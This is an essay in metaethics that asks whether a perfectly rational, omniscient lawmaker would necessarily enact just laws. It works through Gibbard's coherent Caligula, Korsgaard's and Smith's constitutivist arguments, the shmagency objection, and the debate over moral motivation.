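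This isolates the case that matters, a stable preference about Tuesdays that does not rest on a mistake. Nobody can exploit a man with this preference by moving his operation back and forth, so he is not irrational under the instrumental theory. Chappell concludes that the man is irrational, but makes clear that this conclusion rests on intuition. The intuition is strong, but Street can answer that the preference is merely very strange.

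Even if Parfit is right about Tuesdays, his argument might not rule out many unjust lawmakers. He also discussed a man who cares about suffering less than a mile away and not at all about suffering further off. A ruler who cared only about people within a mile of the palace would be irrational in a similar way. But few tyrants care about distance itself. The king can say that his clan raised him and fought for him, which at least looks like a reason to prefer them. And a ruler who wanted all of his subjects to suffer wouldn't be making an arbitrary distinction between them.

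### An ideally coherent Caligula

In 1999, the philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent ruler named after the Roman emperor Caligula. Barros (2019) explains in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents* that this Caligula's only policy in life is to maximise the suffering of others, and that he passes the usual test of whether someone's values are consistent.

Suppose that he is also omniscient and makes the laws. Let *S*(*o*) be the total suffering of everyone except Caligula in outcome *o*. His utility function is then just

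U(*o*) = *S*(*o*)

In an invented case, the harvest has failed in a city of 1,000 people, and Caligula is considering three laws for the coming year:

- **Equal rations.** Everyone is a little hungry and suffers 2 units, which makes 2,000.
- **Rations for half the city.** The other 500 people suffer 25 units each before they starve, which makes 12,500.
- **Burn part of the grain.** Everyone barely survives and suffers 20 units, which makes 20,000.

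Caligula burns the grain knowing exactly how hungry each person will be. His preferences satisfy all the axioms of expected utility theory, because he ranks outcomes by a single number and would rank gambles by its expected value. The corrupt dean from the money-pump argument therefore couldn't profit by trading with him.

Some of his laws would look good. He would punish murder and pay doctors to keep his subjects alive, because the dead don't suffer. He would also know exactly how much suffering his subjects could take before they revolted, and stop just short of that. A less informed or less consistent Caligula would probably do less harm.

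If there are facts about justice, Caligula knows that burning the grain is unjust, and nothing prevents him from choosing the fair law. So if he is perfectly rational, premise 3 of the argument for just laws is false. He is a harder case than the king because burning the grain serves his only goal, whereas the king might have some affection or scruple that a critic could appeal to.

Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard deny that a fully coherent agent could have torturing people as a final goal. Humean constructivists think one could. On their view, as Walden describes it, we have no grounds for saying you have a reason to avoid a pain or ease someone's suffering if nothing in your own outlook favours it. Street therefore accepts that Caligula has most reason to torture people. She calls agents like him "ideally coherent eccentrics".

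Street argues that this is less shocking than it sounds. When we picture Caligula, we picture a human being, and nearly every human being has some feelings that torture would offend. Someone without such feelings would be more like an intelligent alien than like any tyrant in history. Street's concession also covers only what Caligula has reason to do, and the rest of us still have every reason to stop him.

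Barros, who defends Street, says that people who disagree about values spend much of their time looking for inconsistencies in each other's views, and that hardly anyone is completely coherent. Part of our feeling that Caligula must be going wrong may therefore come from expecting to find an inconsistency in his views. Barros guesses that some of this feeling, though probably not all of it, would fade once people accepted that Caligula is coherent, and says that this would need testing. If Barros is right, the intuition against Caligula is weaker evidence than it seems. But the suffering of a thousand people also seems to count against burning the grain, whatever Caligula wants, and his coherence doesn't explain that intuition away.

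Gibbard himself can criticise Caligula without accusing him of any mistake of fact or logic. *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (Gibbard, 2007) treats judgments about what someone ought to do as something like plans, including plans for situations that will never arise, such as being Brutus on the Ides of March. A senator can plan never to torture anyone, even if she were Caligula, and she thereby judges that Caligula ought to stop. But Gibbard says his theory allows any coherent answer to questions about right and wrong, and Caligula's plan seems to be one. So the senator disagrees with Caligula, but she can't necessarily point to anything he has overlooked.

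### Whether it is arbitrary to favour oneself

Caligula would presumably object if someone burned his dinner. If his hunger gives him a reason to stop them, we can fairly ask why his subjects' hunger doesn't give him a reason to leave the grain alone.

Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that refusing to take this step is somehow defective. He began with prudence. Someone who will need Italian next summer has a reason to start learning it now, even if the prospect doesn't yet excite him. If he denied this, he would fail to treat the present as one time among others. Nagel thought that concern for other people has a similar structure. A man with a broken leg thinks there is a reason to relieve the pain. He can also view his situation impersonally, as one in which someone, who happens to be him, has a broken leg. If the reason disappears from that view, Nagel said, he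 is a kind of practical solipsist, who doesn't fully accept that he is one person among others who are equally real.

This gives the question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" more force than it may seem. Most people would resent the treatment as well as dislike it, because they would think their pain gave the other person a reason to stop. If it did, other people's pain gives them a reason to stop too.

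Much depends on how far indifference to other people is like indifference to one's own future. *The Politics of the Self* (2008) describes imaginary Anchorites, who are indifferent to one another, and Super-Anchorites, whose lives consist of brief moments that are just as indifferent to one another. If we think a Super-Anchorite is irrational to ignore its own future, we may wonder why it is any more rational for an Anchorite to ignore its neighbour. But we could also think that both creatures are just very unlike us, rather than irrational.

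An egoist has a better reply to Nagel. He can say that everybody has a reason to pursue their own goals, a principle that treats him like everyone else. Both chess players have a reason to try to win, and White can decline to help Black without being a solipsist. Caligula could agree that his subjects have excellent reasons to hide their grain. By the time of *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel accepted that some reasons belong only to particular people. A man who wants to climb Kilimanjaro has a reason to climb it, but strangers don't have the same reason to help him up. Nagel still thought that pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it. That claim about pain may well be true, but it doesn't follow just from recognising that other people are real.

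The philosopher David Pearce made a related argument, based on perfect knowledge, on the forum LessWrong. In his example, Jane wants a burger and gives no weight to the cow's stronger preference not to be killed. Pearce thought that Jane's sense of being special is an illusion of perspective, and that she could not disregard the cow's preference if she knew perfectly what every life was like from the inside. In a later version, Jane and Jill are slave owners who want a comfortable life, and their slaves want to be free even more strongly. Jill frees her slaves because their preference is stronger. Jane admits that it is stronger but follows her own preference, which is the only one she can feel. Pearce compared the slaves' preference to that of the pensioner one will become, which is just as hard to feel when one is tempted to raid one's savings.

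Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, replied to the burger example that Jane doesn't falsely believe she is special. She models the world accurately and then works out how to eat as many burgers as possible. A person can understand what someone else wants, and what it is like for them to want it, without wanting them to get it. A blackmailer may understand his victim's fear of exposure better than the victim's friends do, and he uses this knowledge to set his price.

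Pearce also argued that people who enjoy someone else's panic have misrepresented it, since there is nothing enjoyable about being panic-stricken. But Caligula wants his subjects to starve because he knows how horrible it is for them. He doesn't have to think that they enjoy it, just as people who enjoy watching the last act of *Oedipus Rex* don't have to think that Oedipus is enjoying himself.

Pearce's argument would be stronger if omniscience meant having an exact copy of everyone's experiences. A lawmaker like this would want famines to end because it would be hungry. But knowing every truth about a pain doesn't seem to require having it. A doctor who once had kidney stones can know very well what her patient is feeling without being in pain. A lawmaker who shared everybody's feelings would also share their pleasures. If it simply wanted the best balance of pleasure over pain, it would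 behave like the utilitarian lawmaker who gives every citizen equal weight, and would still choose forced labour in some cases.

Even a successful argument against favouring oneself would not show that a perfectly rational lawmaker must pass just laws. Caligula could stop favouring himself by trying to maximise everyone's suffering, including his own. He would then be perfectly impartial, but his laws would be no better.

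Henry Sidgwick doubted that reason supports only one side of this dispute. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he found it self-evident that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's. He also thought it reasonable for people to prioritize their own happiness, because the distinction between people is real and fundamental. If doing what is best for everyone sometimes costs us our own happiness, and no God makes up for the loss, the two principles conflict, and Sidgwick saw no rational way to decide between them. Philosophers call this the dualism of practical reason.

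If Sidgwick is right, an omniscient lawmaker whose throne depended on an unjust law could rationally keep the law or repeal it. More strangely, his view implies that Caligula may rationally pursue other people's suffering if he enjoys it enough. If he gets no pleasure from it, he is irrational to pursue it, because he serves neither his own happiness nor the general happiness.

The egoist half of the dualism is also a claim about goals. Korsgaard (2000), in *The Myth of Egoism*, notes that many philosophers believe in a principle of practical reason that directs people to maximise the satisfaction of their own desires. But instrumental rationality doesn't require anyone to aim at their own happiness. Someone who says it is irrational to sacrifice oneself for strangers therefore thinks, like Parfit, that what people want can be irrational.

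### Putting goals into the definition

If perfect rationality only requires having consistent preferences and choosing the best means to one's goals, Caligula is perfectly rational and is a counterexample to the argument for just laws. If it also requires having the right goals, Caligula may not qualify and the lawmaker may have to be just, but part of the conclusion is then already in the definition of "rational".

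Benjamin Kiesewetter, in *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017), and Errol Lord, in *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018), both argue that being rational consists in responding correctly to the reasons one has access to. They have grounds for this view besides condemning tyrants, since it also promises to explain what is wrong with incoherence. If a minister believes both that a dam is safe and that it isn't, at least one of her beliefs must go against her evidence, so she is failing to respond correctly to her reasons. The definition doesn't mention justice, so it isn't obviously circular.

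An omniscient lawmaker knows every fact that could be a reason, so on this kind of view, if it is also perfectly rational, it should always do what it has most reason to do. But if Williams and Street are right that reasons depend on an agent's own motivations, Caligula responds perfectly to his reasons when he burns the grain. The definition excludes him only if, as Parfit believed, some reasons don't depend on an agent's motivations. Even then, Lord's theory may not exclude him, because Lord thinks that people have access to a reason only if they know how to use it. Someone who had no idea how to treat suffering as a reason against anything might not count as irrational.

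The requirements of coherence rest partly on intuition, though defenders of the instrumental view sometimes suggest that only goals are a matter of opinion. Gibbard discusses an example of Richard Zeckhauser's that shows this reliance on intuition. A man has to play Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, and can pay to remove it. In another version there are four bullets, and he can pay to remove one of them. Most people would pay less in the version with four bullets, but orthodox decision theory implies that he should pay more.

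To see why, suppose he first has to play with three bullets. If he survives, he has to play with two, but can pay to remove both. His chance of surviving is 3/6 × 4/6 = 1/3 if he doesn't pay and 3/6 if he does, the same as in the version with four bullets. So removing one of four bullets should be worth as much to him as removing both of two, which is surely worth more than removing a single bullet. Each step is intuitive, but most people's intuition is that he should pay more to remove the single bullet than to remove one of four.

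Gibbard sides with the orthodox theory because he thinks we would lose more by rejecting it, and he admits that this is controversial. Someone who agrees with Parfit can ask why intuition may decide what to pay for a bullet but not whether agony matters. Gibbard does argue that coherence matters because incoherent plans can't all be carried out. Caligula can carry out all of his plans, so the cases differ, but it doesn't follow that incoherence is the only thing rationality can condemn.

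In *Fitting Things Together* (2021), Alex Worsnip argues that there are two kinds of rationality, responding to reasons and being coherent. Coherence concerns how a person's attitudes fit together. His paper *What is (in)coherence?* proposes, roughly, that attitudes are incoherent if having them involves a disposition to give up at least one of them once you see clearly that you have them all. For example, suppose someone intends to catch the eight o'clock train and believes that she has to leave by half past seven, but doesn't intend to leave by then. She will normally change something when she notices this. Caligula, by contrast, can see all of his attitudes clearly and is content with them.

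But coherence in this sense rules out weakness of will as well as inconsistent preferences. Caligula can't coherently keep his law while judging that he ought to repeal it. If he ought to repeal it, he knows this, because he is omniscient. He can therefore keep the law without weakness of will only if the facts about justice don't include facts about what he ought to do.

Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) offers "a rather cheap way of establishing realism about value". *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) agrees that this kind of realism is easy to establish, or at least as easy as realism about other high-level properties. But it adds that realists have wanted more than this, and quotes Gibbard's remark that when we reason about what to do, we have to think as if some properties included a "conclusive to-be-doneness". Without this to-be-doneness, an omniscient Caligula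 would know that burning the grain is unjust in much the same way as he knows how long it will burn, and he would still have to decide whether to light it.

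## Whether being a rational agent commits one to justice

Defining rationality so that it requires good goals would exclude Caligula, but only by assuming part of the conclusion. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), the philosopher Immanuel Kant argued instead that moral requirements are requirements of reason, which apply to anyone who can act for reasons, whatever that person wants. He thought that a perfectly rational being, such as God, would always meet them, and that the word "ought" doesn't apply to such a being because it is meant for those who might do something else. If Kant was right, a perfectly rational lawmaker always passes just laws, and we don't have to assume that it starts with just goals.

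Constitutivism is the view that moral requirements follow from what it is to be an agent, roughly as the requirement to move bishops diagonally follows from what it is to play chess. Schafer (2019) holds in *Kant* that we can read Kant as a constitutivist of sorts, whose constitutivism is part of a much more general approach that starts philosophy from our basic rational capacities.

### Kant's two tests

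Kant's formula of universal law is that people should act only on maxims they could at the same time will to be universal laws. A maxim is the principle someone acts on, such as "When I need money, I will borrow it and falsely promise to pay it back." To test a maxim, we imagine a world in which everyone acts on it.

The first test is whether the maxim could still work in that world. If everybody who was short of money made false promises, lenders would stop believing them, and a false promise would no longer get anyone a loan. So the maxim fails the test, and commentators call this kind of failure a contradiction in conception.

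The second test, for a contradiction in the will, is whether the person could consistently want to live in that world. Kant's example is a comfortable man who never helps people in need. A world where nobody helps anyone is possible, but Kant says the man can't will it, because he will sometimes need help himself.

Neither test mentions happiness or fairness, so the formula doesn't seem to assume any just goals. We can apply it to the invented country where 90 people belong to group A and 10 to group B. Suppose the ruler's maxim is "When enslaving a minority makes the majority better off, I will enslave it."

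This maxim seems to pass the first test. Slave societies have lasted for centuries, and the ruler's policy would work just as well if every other ruler had the same one. Onora O'Neill argued in *Consistency in Action* (1985) that slaveholding can't be universal, because if everybody held slaves, everybody would have property rights and nobody would be a slave. That is a good objection to the maxim "I will own slaves". But the ruler's maxim is to enslave others only if there is a minority to enslave and one has the power to do it, and everyone could follow that conditional policy at the same time.

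The second test is more promising. The ruler needs his own freedom for almost everything he wants to do. In a world where all rulers acted on his maxim, he might lose that freedom if a foreign army captured him or a coup put his group in the minority. So he can't want to live in that world without wanting something that could wreck his plans.

This works against most real rulers, but not against one who knows that nobody will ever capture or depose him. Sidgwick raised a similar objection to Kant's example of the uncharitable man, arguing that a strong man might weigh the chances and conclude that people like him would gain more than they lost if nobody helped anybody. An omniscient lawmaker wouldn't need to weigh the chances, because it knows what will happen to it. Barbara Herman (1984) defended Kant by arguing that human beings, however strong, can never be sure that they won't need help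 with something they can't give up. But this is true of human beings because they are limited and depend on one another, unlike a lawmaker that knows everything and can't be harmed.

In *On What Matters*, Parfit found a problem with Kant's formula that doesn't depend on anyone being invulnerable. Someone who applies the formula imagines everyone doing the same thing to others, rather than others doing it to him, as he would if he followed the golden rule. Men who treated women as inferior could easily will that all men did so, since they already lived in that world and liked it. Similarly, a ruler from group A could will that everyone in a position to exploit group B did so.

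### How to describe what the ruler is doing

The result of the test also depends on how we describe the ruler's maxim. The same decree could come from any of these:

- **"I will use force on people whenever it gets me what I want."** If everyone did this, people would use force on him, so he can't will it.
- **"I will enslave a minority whenever this makes the majority better off."** He can't will this if he might end up in a minority.
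- **"I will make the people of B work for the people of A."** He belongs to A and always will, so it costs him nothing if everyone acts on this maxim.

An innocent act can also fail the universalizability test if it is described badly. A woman who swims at six in the morning because the pool is empty could not achieve her purpose if everybody swam at six. But everyone could act on the maxim "I will swim when the pool is quiet", and she would probably accept that as a description of what she is doing.

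Kantians reply that a maxim is the principle a person really acts on, which we can identify by asking what would have changed the person's mind. If the ruler would just as readily have enslaved group C had C been easier to capture, his principle is not about B, and he has to test the more general maxim. An omniscient lawmaker would know this about itself, so it couldn't pass the test by choosing a convenient description of its maxim.

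That seems right, and it deals with rulers who enslave B out of greed and then invent a theory about B, but not with a king who honestly acts on the narrow maxim. Perhaps he loves his own clan, would never enslave any of its members, and doesn't care what other kings do. Other rulers might pass an even stricter test, like the fanatical Nazi Hare described, who sincerely thinks that he too should be killed if he turns out to be Jewish. Few people are like this, but the argument for just laws has to cover every possible lawmaker.

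In another formula, Kant held that we should always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he meant roughly the capacity to set ends and act for reasons. Under this formula, forced labour is wrong however it is described. But the ruler can ask why he must treat the humanity of people in B as an end.

### Korsgaard's argument

Korsgaard tried to answer this in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). Her argument starts from the fact that people value things at all, and it doesn't matter which things they are. In outline:

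1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. Just having the desire doesn't answer the question, so they need a reason.
2. They get their reasons from what Korsgaard calls practical identities, the roles and commitments under which they value themselves, such as being a parent, a doctor or somebody's friend.
3. People can give up most of these identities. A doctor can leave medicine. But she needs some identity, because otherwise she would have no reason to do anything. That need comes from her humanity, since she is a reflective creature who can't act without reasons.
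4. So if she treats any of her roles as a source of reasons, she is committed to valuing her own humanity.
5. If she values humanity in herself, she has to value it in everyone else.

Suppose a king signs a forced-labour decree because he is the head of his clan. He could have left the clan and become a monk, so his position gives him reasons only because he endorses it. In Korsgaard's view, he must therefore think that what he endorses as a reflective human being matters. Since the people he is enslaving are also reflective human beings, she holds that he must think what they endorse matters too.

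Step 4 is open to doubt. We need oxygen to value anything, but that doesn't mean we have to value oxygen for its own sake. The king could see his capacity to reflect and choose as a useful tool. He might also think he is loyal to his clan because it deserves loyalty, and that it would matter even if he didn't endorse it. Korsgaard would ask where else its importance could come from, and a moral realist would answer that some things simply are important. Caligula, whom Gibbard first described in a discussion of Korsgaard's book, also seems able to value other people's suffering without valuing his own humanity.

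Even if we accept step 4, step 5 depends on how the king values his humanity. Two people might want to preserve their houses for different reasons. The first values hers as a fine Georgian building, so she should also want to preserve the equally fine Georgian building next door. The second values his because it is his home. He can see that his neighbour has the same reason to preserve the house next door, but he doesn't have to want to preserve it himself. If the king values his humanity in the second way, he can consistently admit that his labourers value theirs and still send them to the mines.

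### Whether reasons are public

Korsgaard agrees that if reasons were private, consistency would only require me to admit that your humanity gives you reasons, as mine gives me reasons. But she thinks reasons are public by nature, so we can share their force. She compares them to meanings, following Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a language only one person could understand.

In one of Korsgaard's examples, a teacher and a student try to arrange a meeting. The teacher suggests meeting straight after class, but the student has another class then. The teacher treats that class as a reason for both of them to look for a different time, rather than bargaining as if each had a separate set of reasons. Korsgaard also points out that people can't hear a language they know as mere noise. If someone calls my name, I have a reason to stop, and if I walk on, I am ignoring a person.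 She thinks a tormentor whose victim tells him to stop is in a similar position.

The teacher and the student both want to meet, though. Suppose the king intercepts a letter in which the labourers plan their escape. He understands all of it, including why they want to be free, and he doubles the guard. The labourers' reasons are public in that anybody can understand them, but Korsgaard needs the stronger claim that anybody who understands them thereby has some reason to help, or at least not to stand in the way. Wittgenstein's argument, even if it succeeds, is about understanding, so it doesn't show that the king has made a mistake about the letter.

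In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard also compares other people to one's own future self. If I decide today to see the dentist tomorrow, my reasons have to count for me tomorrow too, or I won't go. So I already share reasons with my future self, and Korsgaard thinks sharing them with other people is much the same. This is close to Nagel's argument from prudence, and the king can give a similar reply. He has to share reasons with his future self to carry out any plan that takes longer than a moment, but he can carry out his plans for the labourers without sharing their reasons.

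### Smith's ideal agent

Michael Smith's version doesn't require reasons to be public. *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, a lecture he gave in China in 2018, starts from a simple account of agents as beings that form beliefs about the world and act to realise their desires. A fish that swims somewhere because it wrongly believes there is food there has failed by a standard internal to its own action. People can also fail by responding badly to their evidence, or by letting a weaker desire win. For example, someone who cares more about health than pleasure may get carried away by the smell of an unhealthy dish and eat it.

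Smith admits that none of these criticisms applies to someone who simply wants to hurt people. We could therefore agree with Kant that a moral prohibition is by definition a requirement of reason, agree with Hume that reason doesn't require any particular goals, and conclude, as Mackie does, that there are no moral prohibitions. To avoid this conclusion, Smith asks what an agent would be like if it had the capacities of an agent to the greatest possible degree.

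This ideal agent can know what the world is like, whatever it is like, and can realise its desires, whatever they are. But these two abilities can conflict. Suppose the agent wants to believe that grass is red. If grass is green, the agent can't both satisfy this desire and know what colour grass is. Smith concludes that an ideal agent must also have a generally dominant desire not to interfere with its own capacity to know things. He argues in the same way that it must want not to interfere with its capacity to realise its desires, now or in the future. And because it can lose both of these rational capacities through neglect, it must also want to develop and maintain them.

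So far, the agent cares only about itself. Smith then compares its relation to its future self with other people's relation to it. My future self is at the mercy of what I want now, just as I am at the mercy of what other people want. Even when other people leave an ideal agent alone, its capacities are fragile if those people could easily have had the desire and the strength to interfere. Its capacities are as secure as possible only if the people around it are also ideal agents, who are committed to helping and not interfering, and who know how to control themselves if they feel tempted. The same standard applies to every ideal agent, so each must want to help everybody and not interfere with anybody.

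If the argument works, forced labour is irrational, because it stops the people of B from living as they choose. Smith thinks reason requires us to contribute to a society that provides everyone with basic education, healthcare and equality of opportunity, and that leaves people free to live on their own terms as long as they don't impinge on others' freedom. In discussing a person's relation to their future self, he also distinguishes a desire not to interfere from a desire to minimise total interference. If this distinction also holds between people, a lawmaker would not enslave ten people even to stop a neighbouring ruler from enslaving twenty.

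These principles still leave a lot open. For example, a tax that pays for schools helps children to develop their capacities but interferes with what taxpayers can do. Smith says that when helping conflicts with not interfering, our idea of an ideal agent will give us what guidance it can, but this is not much help to a lawmaker deciding whether to impose the tax.

Prejudice may also shape philosophers' idea of the ideal agent. Paakkunainen (2026), in *Disability and Nature-First Constitutivism*, argues that widespread negative assumptions about disability distort our view of human capacities for agency and of what counts as a defect in them. We may then overlook the possibility that some disabled people's ways of acting are compatible with being an excellent agent. A philosopher trying to work out what an omniscient lawmaker would do might have these prejudices, even though the lawmaker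 would not.

### Whether an invulnerable lawmaker needs such desires

An omniscient lawmaker already knows what colour grass is. Smith could still say that its knowledge is not fully secure if it might have wanted to believe something false and had the power to deceive itself. So it may need a desire to protect its own capacities.

It is harder to see why the lawmaker would need other people to want to help it. The king's subjects can't deceive him if he is omniscient, and they can't stop him if he is invulnerable. Smith can reply that a king who is invulnerable only because he has a loyal army would be defenceless if the army deserted. This is a good reply about kings who depend on armies, but suppose that nothing the lawmaker's subjects could easily have wanted or done would have threatened it. Its capacities are then secure whether or not its subjects want to help it.

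Perhaps the lawmaker wants something from other people that it can't get by force. A tyrant who wants people to love him freely needs them to have minds of their own. Smith restricts his claim about living among ideal agents to agents with social desires, which they can realise only by interacting with others. But Caligula's desire to make other people suffer is social in this sense, and he can satisfy it without their cooperation.

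The argument has a gap even for vulnerable agents. Your desire to help me makes my capacities more secure, but my desire to help you makes yours more secure. Smith connects the two by applying the same standard to everyone. If my neighbours have to be ideal for me to be ideal, and ideal agents help one another, then I must want to help them too. Being an ideal agent then depends on having the right neighbours. A real lawmaker governs ordinary people, so if it has social desires, it can't be ideal by Smith's standard, no matter how much it knows or how well it reasons. Smith could say that it should still do what an ideal version of itself would want. But we would usually call a vulnerable ruler with dangerous neighbours unlucky, and it seems odd to count this against the ruler's rationality.

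A critic can also object that Smith's ideal agent can't realise every desire. If it wanted to starve a city, its dominant desire not to interfere would stop it. Smith replies that an agent exercises its capacity properly if it acts on the stronger of two conflicting desires. But an agent whose dominant desire was to protect only its own capacities would also meet this standard. It would avoid fooling itself about grass too, but it could still starve the city.

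### Why be an agent?

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objected that even if one of these arguments succeeds and every agent is committed to justice, we could still ask why anyone should care about being an agent. He imagined a "shmagent", who is very similar to an agent but lacks whatever feature is supposed to commit agents to morality. Leffler (2024), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, explains the objection with chess. The game has rules and an aim, but someone who doesn't care about winning can do something else. A tyrant could similarly admit that he is not an agent in Korsgaard's sense and that his decrees are not strictly actions, and still have his soldiers round up the labourers.

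Constitutivists usually reply that nobody can quit agency the way one can quit a game of chess. If I decide to stop being an agent, I have made a decision, which is something agents do. Even asking whether to be an agent is an exercise of agency, so I cannot ask Enoch's question from outside agency.

Enoch objects that something can be inescapable without giving us a reason to do it well. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day for the rest of his life can't avoid playing, but he may have no reason to try to win. A constitutivist can answer that the prisoner can stop caring about winning because he has other aims, while an agent has no aims outside agency. This is a fair point about agency in general, but it doesn't show that agency includes a commitment to anyone else's humanity.

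In *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* (2018), Hille Paakkunainen argued that constitutivists don't need to show that there is a reason to be an agent, because the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even without one. Parenthood seems to work like this. A man may have had no reason to become a father, but now that he is one, he has good reason to feed his child. The reply is persuasive if the nature of agency does generate the reasons that constitutivists claim.

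### Leffler's new shmagents

Leffler accepts for the sake of argument that we can't choose to stop being agents. But some beings might be very similar to us without ever having been agents in the constitutivist's sense. He imagines Martians, who act on pairs of beliefs and desires in the way Hume described, and Saturnians, who act on single mental states that both represent a fact and motivate them to bring it about. Both are intelligent and knowledgeable, seem to deliberate, and prefer some things to others. On Korsgaard's theory, they are not agents, because a commitment to Kant's moral law isn't built into their psychology. Leffler thinks that morality should still apply to them, and that constitutivism can't explain why it does.

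A constitutivist could accept this limit and say that justice binds only beings who can step back from their desires and freely decide which to act on. We don't mind if this exempts cats, but it is more worrying if it exempts an omniscient Martian with ten million subjects.

Some constitutivists argue instead that agency is valuable, so we have good reason to be agents rather than shmagents. Leffler replies that something very close to agency may be at least as valuable. Suppose that following Kant's moral law makes people happier but forbids lying, even to a murderer who comes to your door every Tuesday to ask whether your friend is inside. Someone who was committed to the moral law on every day except Tuesday would get the same benefits and could also save the friend. Similarly, a lawmaker who treated everyone justly except one small group might get nearly all the order and prosperity that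 just laws bring.

Leffler then makes the same objections to constitutivist accounts of coherence principles, such as the principle that we should intend whatever we believe is necessary for our ends. Some philosophers think this principle has authority because following it is part of what it is to be an agent or to have intentions. Leffler imagines creatures who follow the same principle except at 2 a.m. on Tuesdays, and calls their version "shmationality". They would be very hard to tell apart from us, and they could ask why they should follow our principle rather than their own. Appealing to the value of coherence doesn't settle this either, because incoherence would be better if a burglar would otherwise kill your family.

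This is awkward for followers of Hume who think that coherence binds everyone but justice is optional. If they reject Korsgaard's theory because a tyrant can ask why he should be an agent, they can't defend coherence by saying it is part of agency. They could still rely on Gibbard's point about carrying out plans, because Leffler's objections apply only to constitutivist defences.

The shmagency objection threatens the argument for just laws less than it threatens constitutivism. Enoch and Leffler doubt whether the requirements of agency have authority over beings who might not be agents, but the lawmaker in this argument is stipulated to be perfectly rational. If Korsgaard or Smith had proved that perfectly rational agents must be just, a shmagent tyrant would not be a counterexample, because it would not be a perfectly rational agent. But the conclusion would then not cover some beings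 that know everything and always choose the best means to their goals. If we count all such beings as perfectly rational agents, the proof has to cover them too. Neither Korsgaard nor Smith has shown that a ruler like Caligula, who needs nothing from his subjects except their suffering, must value their humanity or want to protect their capacities.

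## Whether knowing what is just moves a rational lawmaker

Korsgaard and Smith try to show that any rational agent is committed to justice because of what agency involves. An older and simpler idea is that anyone who really knew which laws were just would want to pass them. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates defends a version of this when he argues that nobody knowingly does wrong.

Socrates argues that people who give in to a pleasure have misjudged how large it is, though most people believe they can give in while knowing that something else is best. Nearby pleasures look bigger than they are, as nearby objects do, so a man who gets drunk tonight and suffers for it tomorrow has overestimated tonight's pleasure. An omniscient lawmaker could measure pleasures and pains exactly, and so would never make this mistake.

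But this argument is about what is best for the person choosing. At most, it shows that a perfectly informed tyrant would never give up a large pleasure for a small one. To show that the tyrant would also rule justly, Socrates has to establish that doing wrong always harms the wrongdoer more than it benefits him, as he argues in the *Gorgias*.

Plato's *Republic* raises a different problem. The rulers of its ideal city are philosophers who have spent decades learning what the Good is. They would rather go on contemplating it than govern, so Socrates says that the founders must compel them to take their turn in office. Glaucon objects that this wrongs the philosophers by giving them a worse life than they could have had. Socrates answers that the city educated them for this purpose, so the demand is just, and just people won't refuse it. He admits that philosophers who educated themselves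 in other cities would have no such obligation. They might know the Good equally well and still decline to govern, and an omniscient being might likewise have no interest in passing any laws.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) reports that J. L. Mackie thought Plato trusted philosopher-rulers with unchecked power because knowing the Good would make them pursue it, whatever else they wanted. But Plato's city also tests future rulers for loyalty from childhood and forbids them private property and families of their own. These precautions suggest some doubt about how far knowledge can be trusted, though Plato may have wanted them only for the years before the philosophers see the Good, at about fifty.

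### Internalism and externalism

The modern dispute is about motivational internalism, which Bromwich (2013) states as the thesis that, necessarily, if I sincerely judge that I morally ought to do something, I will be motivated to do it. A weaker version holds that someone who judges that she ought to do something is either motivated to do it or to that extent irrational.

Suppose a minister says he ought to resign but is too depressed to feel inclined to do anything. On the unrestricted version, he can't have sincerely judged that he ought to resign. The weaker version allows that he did, but implies that his depression is interfering with his rationality. The weaker version is enough for the argument about just laws, because that argument concerns a perfectly rational lawmaker.

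Motivational externalists hold that moral judgments motivate a person only if that person has a relevant desire (Finlay, *Metaethics*, 2012). Most people want to act rightly, or at least want their neighbours to think well of them, so externalists can explain why moral judgments usually move people. But on this view, a lawmaker with no such desire could know which laws are just and not care.

*Motivação moral* (2022), a Portuguese overview of the dispute, examines Michael Smith's argument for internalism. Smith starts from the fact that a good person's motives change when her moral judgments do. Suppose a legislator supports a ban on night work because she thinks it protects workers. A colleague convinces her that the ban is unjust because it keeps women out of well-paid jobs, and she now wants to vote against it. An internalist can say that the new motive came with the new judgment. An externalist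 seems to have to say that she has a standing desire to do whatever is right and derives each particular motive from it. Smith thinks this gets good people wrong, because they care directly about the workers and not just about doing what is right, and he calls caring only about rightness as such a fetish.

Externalists reply that a good person can care both about doing what is right and about particular ends, such as other people's welfare. This seems right, and a desire to do whatever is right would be particularly useful to a legislator who might discover that she has been wrong for years. An omniscient lawmaker would never discover that it had been wrong, so it would not undergo the changes of motive that Smith wants to explain.

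In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey of academic philosophers, roughly two in five respondents accepted or leaned towards internalism about moral motivation, and nearly as many favoured externalism. The survey also asked about Aristotelian, Humean and Kantian accounts of practical reason, and none had a majority.

### Beliefs and desires

Much of the dispute depends on whether a belief can motivate anyone by itself. According to the Humean theory of motivation, it can't, because motivation always requires a desire too. Hume's merchant, for example, adds up his debts only because he wants to pay them. If beliefs about justice work the same way, a king who knows that his decree is unjust will repeal it only if he also wants something that repealing it would achieve.

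This makes it hard to hold all of the following claims together:

- Moral judgments are beliefs.
- Moral judgments necessarily motivate.
- Beliefs motivate only in combination with a separate desire.

Externalists reject the second claim. Expressivists reject the first, but a defender of the argument for just laws can't easily do the same, because premise 1 requires facts about justice. The remaining options are to reject the third claim or weaken the second. Smith, who accepts the Humean theory, weakens the second. He thinks a rational person who believes she has a reason to do something acquires a desire to do it, because having the belief without the desire would be a kind of incoherence.

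Opponents of the Humean theory include Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon. Some think the belief that one should keep a promise can motivate a person directly. Others think this belief produces a desire to keep the promise, and that the two then motivate the person together. Michael Huemer, in *Moral Motivation*, argues that reason sometimes produces moral judgments that can motivate people independently of their desires.

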